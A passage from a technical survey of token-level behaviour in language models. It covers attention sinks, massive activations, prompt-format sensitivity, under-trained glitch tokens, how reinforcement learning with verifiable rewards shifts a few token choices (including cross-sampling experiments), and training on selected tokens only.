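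To test this account, Bai and colleagues compared hiding the prompt's content words from the test case with deleting them. Deletion also prevents the template and stopword positions from taking up information from those words. Llama 7B's accuracy was 72.8% with the content words hidden and 54.9% with them deleted, and the difference across four models ranged from 5.5 to 17.9 points. The content words clearly have an indirect effect, but the comparison doesn't establish where the model stores their information. The labels were visible too, and they may also collect information from the text before them. Deletion also leaves examples made of loose commas and articles, which could lower accuracy for other reasons.

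Deleting the template words from both the examples and the test case reduced accuracy to 0% on every task. Random guessing on a true-or-false task would score about 50%, so a score of zero means that the model did not produce a label at all, which makes the drop less dramatic than it looks. Accuracy returned to its original level when the researchers restored the final cue before the answer.

Bai and colleagues also tested what makes template words useful. Replacing them with the same meaningless strings in every example lowered Llama 33B's score from 81.6% to 68.2%, and using different strings in each example lowered it to 64.2%. Llama 7B's score fell from 74.8% to 15.5% and then to 11.6%. Familiar words and repetition therefore both help, though losing the familiar words hurt Llama 7B much more. With only one example, and so no repetition across examples, Llama 33B still scored 54.0% with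 meaningless strings, compared with zero without a template. Bai and colleagues conclude that such strings work partly by separating the input from the label.

The same ranking of token types appeared in translation, question answering and two chat models. The ranking was less clear in Gemma 3 4B, the newest model tested. Its accuracy was 81.4% with the template words hidden and 85.6% with the content hidden, a much smaller difference than in the main results for the older models.

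### Attention sinks

Attention weights are often highest on tokens that carry little meaning, so they are not a direct measure of a token's influence. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. It is usually the first token of the text, and sometimes a delimiter such as a full stop or newline. According to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), sinks appear even in sequences of random tokens.

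A sink can receive much of the attention and add almost nothing to the output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when no other token is relevant, the head can produce a small output by putting most of its weight on the sink.

While it writes, a language model stores the attention data of earlier tokens in a cache, and a simple way to save memory is to evict the oldest tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rises sharply once the first tokens are gone. Keeping the first four tokens along with the most recent 1,020 brought it back down. Replacing those four tokens with four newlines worked about as well.

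Suppose, for example, that an attention head gives the first token a weight of 0.80 and ten other tokens 0.02 each, and that the first token's value vector is zero. If the first token is evicted, the softmax rescales the other weights to 0.10 each, and the head's output becomes five times as large. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those they received in training.

Keeping only the sinks (the first tokens) and the recent window discards everything in between, whatever it contains, as *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) notes. The model remains fluent, but it can no longer look up a name the user gave early on if that name has left the window.

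### Massive activations and why sinks form

Attention sinks often have massive activations, values thousands of times larger than usual in a few channels of their internal vectors. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that setting these values to zero increases perplexity enormously, while setting them to their average does not hurt performance. The rest of the network therefore relies on them as constants, and they carry little information about the particular text.

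Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how they arise in the Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token has nothing before it to attend to. Attention at that position becomes a fixed linear operation, which turns the token's vector h towards a particular direction s.
2. One or two early feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, amplify that direction. In the affected channels the output is roughly λ(s·h)², with a very large λ, so only a well-aligned vector produces extreme values.
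3. Each block adds its output to a running total. The extreme values therefore persist through the middle of the network, until a late block adds values of the opposite sign and cancels them.
4. Before each attention block, normalization rescales the vector to a fixed length. The extreme channels dominate the result, so different tokens end up with nearly the same vector.
5. Some heads learn to direct attention to this nearly constant vector, which makes the token a sink.

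Whether a token produces massive activations depends far more on its position than on its meaning. When Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary entry in first position, more than 98% of entries produced massive activations in every model they list. Full stops and newlines can also produce them because many early attention heads at those positions attend mostly to the token itself, much as the first token can attend only to itself. In Mistral-7B, however, *House of Cards* (2024) found the massive activations at the first full stop, unless the text began with a special start token.

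This account describes how sinks form but not why training favours them. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Every layer blends information from different positions, and after many layers the representations at those positions could become too similar. A head that attends mainly to a sink adds little to this blending. Sun and colleagues propose a related function, which is to bias some heads towards nearby text.

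A language model can perform well without very large activations or attention sinks. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. An extra normalization step reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8, but the share of heads with a sink hardly changed, going from 46.0% to 44.7%. Attention with learned gates removed the sinks with little effect on perplexity. A model trained with sinks still depends on them, which is why evicting the sink tokens later does so much harm.

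Researchers still disagree about the details. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds a quadratic amplifier in a feed-forward block, but attributes its activation to a single input channel that must pass a certain level. It reports that an earlier explanation from the same year holds for only a few models.

### Structural importance and influence on the answer

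Removing a token tests something different from replacing it with another of the same kind. Evicting the first token can ruin every later prediction, yet a newline in its place works nearly as well. Its importance is structural, because the model needs a token at that position but hardly depends on which one. Replacing "Kyoto, Japan" with "Lima, Peru" leaves the model working normally but changes the answer from "yen" to "sol", so those words influence the content.

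The template word "Answer:" shows the model where a label belongs and gives it a position where it can gather information, but doesn't favour "Sports" over "Business". A researcher who ranks prompt tokens only by the damage from removing them will therefore group tokens that keep the model working with tokens that determine its answer. Also measuring the effect of replacing each token with a plausible alternative helps to separate the two.

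### Small changes in formatting

Changing the spacing, separators or capital letters in a prompt can change the accuracy of the answers without changing the prompt's meaning. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which such changes moved accuracy by up to 76 points on some models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, whose worst score was 9.4%. It also describes an evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking. A benchmark that uses a single prompt may therefore favour one model because of how the prompt is worded.

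These figures are extremes, and the best and worst of many prompts will differ somewhat by chance. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and the wording of the prompt makes no difference, the best of ten versions will still beat the worst by about 15 points on average. Chance can't plausibly explain gaps of 45 or 76 points on a reasonably large test.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, so its 45-point gap is a poor guide to models of 2026. More capable models seem to be less sensitive. *Prompt Design at Scale* cites a comparison in which the choice between plain text and formats such as Markdown or JSON affected GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5, but the effect did not disappear, and no format was best everywhere. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites evidence that the order of examples in a prompt matters much less when there are hundreds of them.

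Some effects persist across prompt versions. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) asked models whether an item belongs to a given set. The order of the set and the item in the prompt consistently affected success, although the question was logically the same.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) explains such effects with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a known point. If f is the score of an answer and h the internal representation of the prompt, then for a slightly different representation h′

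f(h′) ≈ f(h) + ∇f(h) · (h′ − h).

Two prompts with the same meaning can have different representations. A change in format matters most when it moves the representation far in a direction the score is sensitive to.

Someone can also construct a string that dominates a model's behaviour when inserted into a prompt.

### Under-trained "glitch" tokens

Some tokens disrupt a model because they rarely appeared in its training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) traces the problem to training the tokenizer and the model separately. For example, if the tokenizer's training text includes a forum where one user name appears thousands of times, byte-pair encoding may turn that name into a single token. If the developers then leave the forum out of the model's training data, the model never learns to use the token. When the token appears in a prompt, the model may hallucinate or write garbled text.

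Developers can find many such tokens without running any prompts, because the vectors of tokens that never appear in training stay close together. *MUTANT* (2025), which describes a tokenizer for several languages, adds dummy tokens that never occur in the training data, averages their vectors and searches for the real tokens closest to that average.

The kinds of tokens that are under-trained depend on the vocabulary. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examined three coding models and found that most under-trained tokens in CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder were non-Latin words or characters, while 44% of those in StarCoder2 were variable names or parts of them. But the tokenizer alone doesn't determine which tokens cause trouble. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the Llama 2 models had only about a third of their glitch tokens in common, even though they share a tokenizer.

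Sun and colleagues tested which tokens produce massive activations in the first position. In Llama 2 7B, all but 113 of the 32,000 vocabulary entries did. Across the models, the exceptions were mainly under-trained tokens, rare characters whose vectors had barely changed since the start of training.

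## Where reinforcement learning changes a model's token choices

A model that solves more problems after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) must choose some tokens differently. Researchers find these tokens by comparing the base model with the trained model at every position in the same text. They can then swap individual tokens between the two models to measure how much of the gain depends on them.

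### Comparing two models position by position

The researcher gives both models the same prefix and records how far their next-token distributions differ, then adds the next token of the existing text to the prefix and repeats. Neither model generates any of the text, so a difference at one position can't change the text at later ones.

Early comparisons of base and chat models used token ranks. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) looked up the base model's rank for each token that a chat model chose by greedy decoding. A position is unshifted if the token also ranks first in the base model, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower. Few positions were shifted, and *Nudging* (2024) used this finding to make a base model behave like a chat model by inserting a few of the chat model's tokens as the base model wrote. Similar comparisons later helped explain refusals.

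In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared distributions instead of ranks, using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which has a maximum of about 0.69. They studied the base model Qwen2.5-32B and two versions trained with RLVR. One, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO, a common form of RLVR. The other was trained with DAPO, a variant that lets the model change more because it has no penalty for diverging from the base model and allows larger increases in a token's probability in each round of updates.

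The study sampled with a top-p limit of 0.7 and calculated divergence only from the tokens that remained. This can make small differences look large. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, and the trained model gives them 0.75 and 0.25. The JS divergence between the full distributions is only 0.006. But the trained model's first token exceeds the 0.7 limit, so the trained model keeps only that token while the base model keeps both. The divergence rises to 0.14, above the study's threshold of 0.1 for high divergence. Truncation can also hide differences. If one model gives a token a probability of 0.72 and the other gives it 0.99, both keep only that token and the divergence is zero. The truncated values reflect what the models would write under these settings, and the overall pattern was similar with full distributions.

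### How many positions change, and where

On responses to AIME 2024 problems, divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. The DAPO model, which changed at more positions, was more accurate, at about 45% against 26%. The two models differ in more than the training method, so Meng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO, changing only the limit on probability increases. The stricter limit changed fewer positions but produced larger divergences at the positions that changed most.

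Average divergence was highest at the start of a response, where the model chooses an approach, and rose slightly near the end, where it formats the answer and stops. Individual responses also had isolated peaks in between. As with other kinds of critical token, the word alone is a poor predictor of divergence. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, yet divergence was low at most of its occurrences.

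Most low-divergence positions also had low entropy. High-divergence positions under SimpleRL mostly had high entropy in the base model, but under DAPO many had low entropy. DAPO therefore sometimes overrode choices that the base model was confident about. This complicates the view of Wang and colleagues in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that RLVR works mainly on high-entropy tokens.

At high-divergence positions, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three tokens in over 80% of cases under DAPO and over 90% under SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases, it was also the base model's first choice. Only about 5% of the new first choices under DAPO had a probability below 0.01 in the base model, and almost none did under SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly selects among the base model's existing candidates.

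The base model can be very unlikely to write the same response even if each changed token is plausible on its own. If it gave each of 38 changed tokens a probability of 0.3, it would choose all of them about once in 10²⁰ attempts. It might still reach the right answer by another path.

### Supervised fine-tuning changes more positions

Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 responses from a dataset distilled from another model, DeepSeek-R1. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced many more high-divergence positions than DAPO. The divergence was still highest near the start but stayed elevated throughout the response. SFT was also more likely than DAPO to promote tokens that had low probability under the base model.

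Other comparisons also found that reinforcement learning shifts fewer tokens than SFT. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which uses the older rank categories, found that 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% fully shifted after SFT, compared with 95.1% and 0.2% after GRPO. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found lower KL divergence and fewer rank changes after reinforcement learning than after SFT.

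The contrast between RLVR and SFT may depend on the source of the training text as much as on the training method. In RLVR, the model learns from its own responses, which are made of tokens it was already likely to generate. SFT on another model's responses also teaches the other model's vocabulary, layout and other patterns. SFT on the base model's own correct solutions would help separate the effect of the text's source from that of the training method.

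Not every form of RLVR leaves most positions largely unchanged. *Rebellious Student* (2026) found that GRPO stayed close to the base model at most positions, while another variant, RLRT, diverged strongly from it at far more positions.

### Cross-sampling

A divergent position need not affect the answer, since two models may simply prefer different synonyms. Meng and colleagues tested the effect by letting one model write most of the response and taking tokens from the other where they diverged:

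1. Both models read the prompt and the response so far, and the program calculates the JS divergence between their next-token distributions.
2. If the divergence is above a threshold, between 0.03 and 0.1 for Qwen2.5-32B, the next token comes from the second model. Otherwise it comes from the main one.
3. The token joins the prefix for both models, and the process repeats.
4. After a set number of interventions, the main model finishes the response alone. Repeating this with larger numbers shows how accuracy changes.

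In forward cross-sampling, the base model writes the response and the trained model intervenes by choosing some of the tokens. In reverse cross-sampling, the trained model writes and the base model intervenes. An intervention often produces the token the model writing the response would have chosen anyway, so the table gives both the number of interventions and the number of tokens that changed. All counts are averages per response.

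| Problems and trained model | Direction | Interventions | Tokens changed | Share of response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Forward | 75 | 38 | 3.86% | 8.2% → over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Reverse | 51 | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Forward | 410 | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% → over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Reverse | 258 | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
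| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Forward | 26 | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% → over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Reverse | 53 | 31 | 4.73% | 12.7% → under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Forward | 326 | 230 | 6.47% | 5% → over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Reverse | 261 | 181 | 9.89% | 32% → under 4.5% |

On AIME 2024, 38 substitutions per response raised the base model to SimpleRL's accuracy, and 29 reversions undid the gain. DAPO's larger gain took between 173 and 280 changes, partly because its responses are longer. On AIME 2025, the base model with SimpleRL's tokens scored slightly higher than SimpleRL itself, but a gap of one or two points on 30 problems could be chance.

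Forward cross-sampling with no limit on interventions should recover most of the gain almost by design. If the trained model supplies the token wherever the two models differ noticeably, the result is nearly the trained model. Meng and colleagues prove a version of this for a threshold based on KL divergence:

KL(mixed model ‖ trained model) ≤ ε × N,

where ε is the threshold and N is the expected number of positions without an intervention. With ε = 0.03 and N = 900, the limit is 27 nats, which is too loose to guarantee similar answers. At most of those positions, however, the divergence is far below the threshold. The informative result is therefore how few tokens need to change.

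### The gradual rise in accuracy

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of forward interventions and fell almost as steadily with reverse ones. SimpleRL's gain on AIME 2024 averages about 0.4 percentage points per changed token, and DAPO's about 0.13. Both are far below the illustrative 20-point threshold for a pivotal token, so most of the substituted tokens can't be pivotal in the same direction, and many may have no effect.

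Meng and colleagues interpret the smooth curves as a sign that the gains accumulate over many positions, but the curves could also be smooth if each response depended on one decisive token. Each curve averages 32 responses to each of 30 problems, and the decisive token might come fifth in one response and thirtieth in another. The curves also add interventions in text order, so they show the effect of the first ten divergent positions, which may not be the ten most important.

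In reverse cross-sampling, the base model's substituted tokens were mostly reasonable continuations and often looked interchangeable with the tokens they replaced, yet accuracy still fell. Some could change the later text in ways a reader would not expect, as the parenthesis did in Bigelow and colleagues' GPT-3.5 experiments. Substituting one token at a time and sampling rollouts after it would show which ones do.

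### Random positions and other controls

Meng and colleagues report a random-position control for only one combination, DAPO on AIME 2024. Accuracy rose much more slowly when the trained model supplied tokens at random positions. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), much the same team, found the same for three pairs of models in a companion study, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*.

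Random positions are a weak control because the two models agree at most of them, so most substitutions change nothing. A random rule would have to replace about half of all tokens to reach half of the positions where the models differ. The control shows that the gain comes from positions where the models disagree, but not that it depends on which tokens the trained model chooses there.

In an independent study, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter control. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base and a GRPO-trained version of it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed, they used the trained model's most probable token, and elsewhere they sampled from the base model. About 4% of tokens, or roughly 250 per response, came from the trained model. These substitutions raised accuracy from the base model's 10.0%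 to 18.4%. The trained model scored 19.3%, so they recovered 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

As a control, the program used the base model's most likely token at those positions, to test whether the gain comes merely from no longer sampling at random there. All the responses in the table below start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, except those of the base model.

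| What the base model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 10.0% |
| "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% |
| "Alright", then its own favourite token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
| "Alright", then the trained model's favourite token wherever they disagree | 18.4% |

Most of the gain after the first word therefore depends on the trained model's choices. The effect of "Alright" is less certain. Zhang and colleagues attribute 35% of the total gain to it, but starting with "Alright, I" raised accuracy to only 11.6%, which is 17% of the gain. The base model's accuracy ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% across their runs.

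The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of position, accuracy fell to 4.5%, so the most conspicuous replacements were not enough on their own. In the successful responses they examined, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

Borrowing tokens also preserved more variety than using the trained model alone. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixed model solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. The base model solved 61.6%, though the gap between it and the mixed model may be due to chance. RLVR may teach useful token choices while also narrowing the range of solutions, and it seems possible to get the useful choices without all of the narrowing. The mixed model runs both models at every position, so it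 uses more compute per token than either model alone.

### The signed change in log-probability

Divergence measures how much two distributions differ, but not whether training made a particular token more or less likely. Huang and colleagues therefore use the signed change in the token's log-probability:

Δ log p(w) = log p_trained(w) − log p_base(w).

The base model first samples a token. If Δ log p is below a negative threshold, meaning that training made the token clearly less likely, the trained model chooses a replacement. For example, suppose the base model gives "So" a probability of 0.6 and "Wait" 0.4, while the trained model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. If the base model samples "So", Δ log p is ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79 and the trained model chooses the token instead. If the base model samples "Wait", Δ log p is +0.81 and the token stays.

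Huang and colleagues tested this rule on AIME 2024 with three pairs of models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. Replacing 5% to 11% of tokens brought the base model to within one point of the trained model's accuracy. In all three pairs, rules based on divergence needed more replacements, and rules based on entropy needed the most.

Part of this advantage probably comes from how the study counts replacements. In the example, a divergence rule intervenes every time, while the signed rule intervenes only in the 60% of cases where the base model samples "So". In the other 40%, the divergence rule would mostly replace "Wait" with "Wait". Between 29% and 50% of interventions in the cross-sampling table above changed nothing, and comparing the rules without such cases would be useful.

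The curves are also noisy. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, one of the three trained models, accuracy at five neighbouring thresholds ranged from 42.8% to 46.2%, and the study uses the highest value as the point of full recovery.

Huang and colleagues also exaggerated the changes made by training. At the selected positions, they sampled from a distribution with log-probabilities proportional to

(1 + γ) log p_trained(w) − γ log p_base(w), up to a constant,

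with γ between 0.05 and 0.1. This is the same formula that Lin and colleagues use for contrastive estimation, with the trained model as the positive model and the base model as the negative one. The best settings beat the trained model by 1.3 to 2.8 points. But the researchers chose these from ten settings per model on the same 30 problems. Averaged over all ten, the method beat the trained model only for DAPO. It did improve on plain replacement for all three pairs, by about one to two points.

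### A gradient explanation

In RLVR, every token in a response receives the same credit or blame, so the concentration of changes at a few positions needs an explanation. Huang and colleagues show that the gradient from one sampled token, with respect to the model's logits, has a total size of

2 |c| (1 − p),

where p is the token's probability and c depends mainly on how the response's reward compares with its group's average. A token with probability 0.99 contributes 0.02 |c| and one with probability 0.1 contributes 1.8 |c|. Training therefore hardly adjusts the choices that the model was already almost certain to make. The same factor, 1 − p, limits how much a sampled token can change success probability.

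A large gradient from one sample need not produce a lasting change. If two synonyms lead to the right answer equally often, training sometimes pushes towards one and sometimes towards the other, and the pushes cancel on average. A formula in the paper's proofs describes the average push for whole responses. Applied to a single position, with success probability V in place of the reward, it gives

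average push on token w = p(w) × (V(s, w) − V(s)).

For a choice between two tokens, this equals p(1 − p)(V₁ − V₂), which is 0.19 for the year in the head-of-state example and at most 0.01 if one token has a probability of 0.99. This simplified account ignores the limits that GRPO and DAPO place on updates, and it assumes that a change at one position doesn't affect others. It predicts that training will mainly change choices where the model is uncertain and the token it picks affects the outcome, which fits the weaker results of the entropy rule.

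To test whether low-probability tokens matter, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and applied a top-p limit while the model generated its training responses. Even a limit of 0.95 substantially lowered final accuracy, and stricter limits lowered it further. This supports their explanation, but the limit also makes the responses less varied, which could reduce what the model learns from comparing them.

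### Weighting the training signal by divergence

If the important changes occur at a few positions, training might improve by emphasizing them. Meng and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by multiplying each token's advantage, its share of credit or blame, by

1 + 0.3 × (σ(α × KL) − ½),

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. KL is an estimate of how much the model's distribution at that position has changed in the latest round of updates, not since the start of training. A positive α gives more weight to positions that have just changed a lot, up to 1.15. A negative α reduces their weight, down to 0.85, and so favours positions that have changed little.

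| Training | Average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC |
|---|---|
| Standard DAPO | 42.5% |
| More weight where the model has changed little | 44.9% |
| More weight where the model has changed a lot | 45.1% |

Opposite weightings gave almost the same result, so the experiment doesn't show that high-divergence tokens should get more weight. It is also hard to tell how much of the gain is real, because each setting had three training runs and the reported spread for standard DAPO was 1.35 points. Meng and colleagues still see the gains as evidence that a few tokens drive the improvement.

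### Few changed choices do not mean few changed weights

Meng and colleagues also compared the weights before and after training, dividing the total absolute change by the sum of both models' absolute weights. For Qwen2.5-32B, this ratio was 0.0014 after RLVR and 0.0035 after SFT, which means the weights changed by about 0.3% and 0.7% of their size on average. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average changes were about 0.3% and 1.9%.

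They take this as evidence that RLVR makes sparse, targeted changes to the weights. The ratio can show that the total change was small, but a tiny change to every weight can give the same value as a larger change to a few. They also cite more direct evidence from a 2025 study by Mukherjee and colleagues, which reports that the changes are concentrated in relatively small parts of the network.

Training could affect every position and still change few token choices, so a small number of changed choices doesn't show that training affected only a few positions. Suppose training raises the logit of one token by 0.5 at every position. The token's probability would rise from 0.50 to 0.62 at one position, but only from 0.99 to 0.994 at another. Since most positions are nearly deterministic, the models before and after training would still agree at most of them.

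### Locating the positions without the trained model

Cross-sampling can't replace training, because it needs the trained model to choose both the positions and the tokens. The base model alone can identify many of these positions. In *Nudging*, the base model gave no token a probability above 0.5 at 11% of positions. These included over 80% of the positions where a chat model's choice ranked below the base model's top three.

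Zhang and colleagues found something similar for RLVR. The base model's entropy predicted which 10% of positions had the highest KL divergence, with an AUC of about 0.95. But entropy doesn't indicate whether training made the sampled token more or less likely. The best single signal from the base model predicted which 10% of positions had the lowest Δ log p with an AUC of only 0.63 on a separate set of problems.

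Knowing where to change tokens, even accurately, doesn't tell you which tokens to use. Zhang and colleagues chose positions with a classifier based on the base model's signals, then applied a sampling method at those positions that favours responses with the highest overall probability under the base model. Accuracy on the 120 AIME problems was 9.8%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling.

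## Training on selected tokens only

Unlike decoding methods, training methods can use finished answers that are known to be right or wrong. If a few tokens decide the result, it may help to train on those and ignore the rest. Researchers have tried this in preference training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, almost always on mathematics, and most report higher accuracy than from training on every token. But selecting tokens also changes the size of the updates, the entropy of the model's choices and the length of its answers, so higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the researchers selected the right tokens.

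### How a masked loss spreads to other positions

To train selectively, a developer multiplies the loss ℓ(t) of each token by a weight m(t):

L = Σ m(t) ℓ(t) / Σ m(t).

A weight of 1 keeps the token's loss, a weight of 0 masks it, and a value in between reduces its influence.

Some methods divide the summed loss by the sum of the weights, as here, and others divide it by the total number of tokens. If a method selects 8% of tokens and divides by the number selected, each selected token counts 12.5 times as much as in ordinary training. Adam, the usual optimizer, cancels most of this factor because it divides its updates by the recent size of the gradients. But the other 92% of tokens no longer affect the updates, so the model may still learn the selected tokens faster.

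A model uses the same weights at every position, so training at one position changes its predictions at others, including masked ones. The last layer is the easiest place to see this. It computes the logit of a token w as the dot product of a vector for w and the hidden state h at that position. If w is the training token and has probability p, one step of gradient descent adds η(1 − p)h to the vector for w, where η is the learning rate. At another position, with hidden state h′, the logit of w then rises by

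η (1 − p) (h · h′).

With η = 0.1, p = 0.2 and h · h = 10, the logit rises by 0.8 at the trained position, by 0.48 where h · h′ is 6, and not at all where h · h′ is 0. The lower layers change too, including the weights that process the masked tokens, because the selected position attends to those tokens.

### Weighting the rejected answer

Lin and colleagues use the scores from their contrastive estimation in a version of DPO that they call cDPO. Ordinary DPO gives each response a score, which is the sum over its tokens of

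γ log(π(w) / π_ref(w)),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the frozen copy and γ is a constant. The loss is −log σ(accepted score − rejected score), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). In cDPO, the accepted response stays as it is, and each token's term in the rejected response has a weight of 1 − s, where s is the contrastive score. In the earlier invented example, "owed" has a score of 0.01 and therefore a weight of 0.99, while "paid" has a weight of 0.28. Lin and colleagues leave the accepted response alone because favouring some of its tokens could penalize other valid ones.

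The experiments used Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. Their average accuracy on GSM8K was 67.0% before training, 70.5% after ordinary DPO and 77.2% after cDPO. On MATH500 it was 30.1%, 29.4% and 33.4%. RPO, a version of DPO that also trains the model to reproduce the accepted response, came much closer to cDPO, averaging 75.4% on GSM8K and 32.3% on MATH500. For DeepSeek-Math on MATH500, cDPO and RPO differed by one problem in 500.

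Several things besides the choice of tokens could explain the gain over DPO. Any token that both contrastive models predict with near certainty has a weight close to zero, and any rare wording has a weight close to one, whether or not it does harm. The accepted response also keeps its full weight while the rejected one loses some, which shifts the balance between them. In Lin and colleagues' training curves, DPO lowered the probability of both responses, while cDPO raised that of the accepted one, as RPO did. Lin and colleagues also doubled the learning rate for cDPO to make up for the smaller weights. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of the rejected response would test whether the choice of tokens matters, but the main experiments compare cDPO only with other published methods.

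### Single-token pairs

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* uses DPO pairs with a single token on each side. Both tokens follow the same prefix, and the accepted one leads to a higher success probability than the rejected one. This avoids reinforcing harmful tokens that appear in correct responses. For example, the cubic-polynomial solution discussed earlier reached the right answer even though "(a" had lowered V. If that solution were the accepted response in ordinary DPO, training would make "(a" more likely along with the rest of the solution.

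Ko and colleagues used an objective of the same form, Cliff-DPO, and compared different types of cliff. They searched for cliffs in solutions to the 7,473 GSM8K training problems. At each cliff, they tried the ten most probable tokens, with 64 rollouts each, and paired every alternative that did not cause a cliff with the token that did. Depending on the model and the type of cliff, the loss covered between 3,900 and 47,266 tokens, compared with 2.0 to 2.9 million for ordinary DPO. This reduction applies only to the training step, since finding the cliffs takes many rollouts.

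The table shows GSM8K accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. For the last two rows, the researchers cut the training set to the number of tokens available for deterministic cliffs.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 | 39.3 | 61.5 |
| DPO on whole responses | 83.2 | 40.8 | 63.0 |
| cDPO | 84.7 | 45.1 | 66.4 |
| Deterministic cliffs | 82.1 | 41.5 | 63.7 |
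| Uncertain cliffs | 84.6 | 44.5 | 66.8 |
| Sampled-off cliffs | 83.1 | 45.6 | 66.8 |
| Uncertain cliffs, equal number of tokens | 83.0 | 40.7 | 64.5 |
| Sampled-off cliffs, equal number of tokens | 83.0 | 40.2 | 64.0 |

With all the data, training on uncertain and sampled-off cliffs helped more than training on deterministic ones in every model. It also raised accuracy on MATH500 by 1.0 to 4.2 points, compared with 0.3 to 1.2 for deterministic cliffs. Much of the difference on GSM8K comes from the amount of data. With equal numbers of tokens, the lead of uncertain over deterministic cliffs shrinks from 3.1 points to 0.8 for Qwen3-0.6B, and deterministic cliffs help more for Llama-3.2-1B.

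cDPO also beat ordinary DPO here, in models that Lin and colleagues had not tested. The comparison is uneven, however, because cDPO ran for three passes through the data instead of one, with forty times the learning rate.

### Why near-certain tokens hardly move

Training on deterministic cliffs lowered their probability on new problems by at most 0.06 percentage points, and training on the other types lowered the probability of deterministic cliffs by up to 0.24 points. By contrast, training on uncertain cliffs lowered their probability by 1.6 to 5.0 points, and training on sampled-off cliffs lowered theirs by 0.1 to 2.7 points.

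Ko and colleagues attribute this to a strong prior that is difficult to overcome, but the softmax predicts it without any special resistance. Two tokens at the same position share the same normalizing sum, so it cancels out and the loss depends only on the difference between their logits:

−log σ(β × [(u(accepted) − u(rejected)) − (u_ref(accepted) − u_ref(rejected))]).

At the start of training, the gradient on this difference is β/2, no matter how probable the tokens are. But the same change in logits changes a probability near 1 much less than one near 0.5. If the rejected token's logit falls by 0.2 relative to all others, a probability of 0.63 falls to 0.58, while a probability of 0.999 falls only to 0.9988.

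The gains in accuracy are harder to explain, because Ko and colleagues evaluated GSM8K by greedy decoding. A sampled-off cliff is by definition not the model's first choice, so making it less likely can't directly improve a greedy answer. Yet training on sampled-off cliffs raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 61.5% to 66.8%. The improvement must come from other positions, where predictions can also change because all positions share the same weights. In Llama-3.2-1B, training on sampled-off cliffs lowered the probability of uncertain cliffs on new problems by 6.6 points, more than training on uncertain cliffs did. The sampled-off cliffs provided about three times as many training tokens, which may explain the larger effect.

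The deterministic cliffs are a rough control. Most of them are probably sampling noise, as argued earlier, so the rejected token usually did no harm. Training on them still raised the GSM8K scores of the two smaller models by 2.2 points each, more than ordinary DPO did. So some of the benefit of Cliff-DPO may not depend on finding real cliffs. Pairs from random positions would be a cleaner test, because deterministic cliffs are all at positions where the model is nearly certain.

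### Critical token fine-tuning

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, apply selection to supervised training. Their method, critical token fine-tuning (CFT), uses solutions written by the model itself:

1. The model solves the GSM8K training problems by greedy decoding, and the researchers keep the correct solutions.
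2. At each position, they replace the token with the model's second choice and let the model finish greedily. They then do the same with its third choice.
3. If both new solutions give a wrong answer, they mark the original token as critical.
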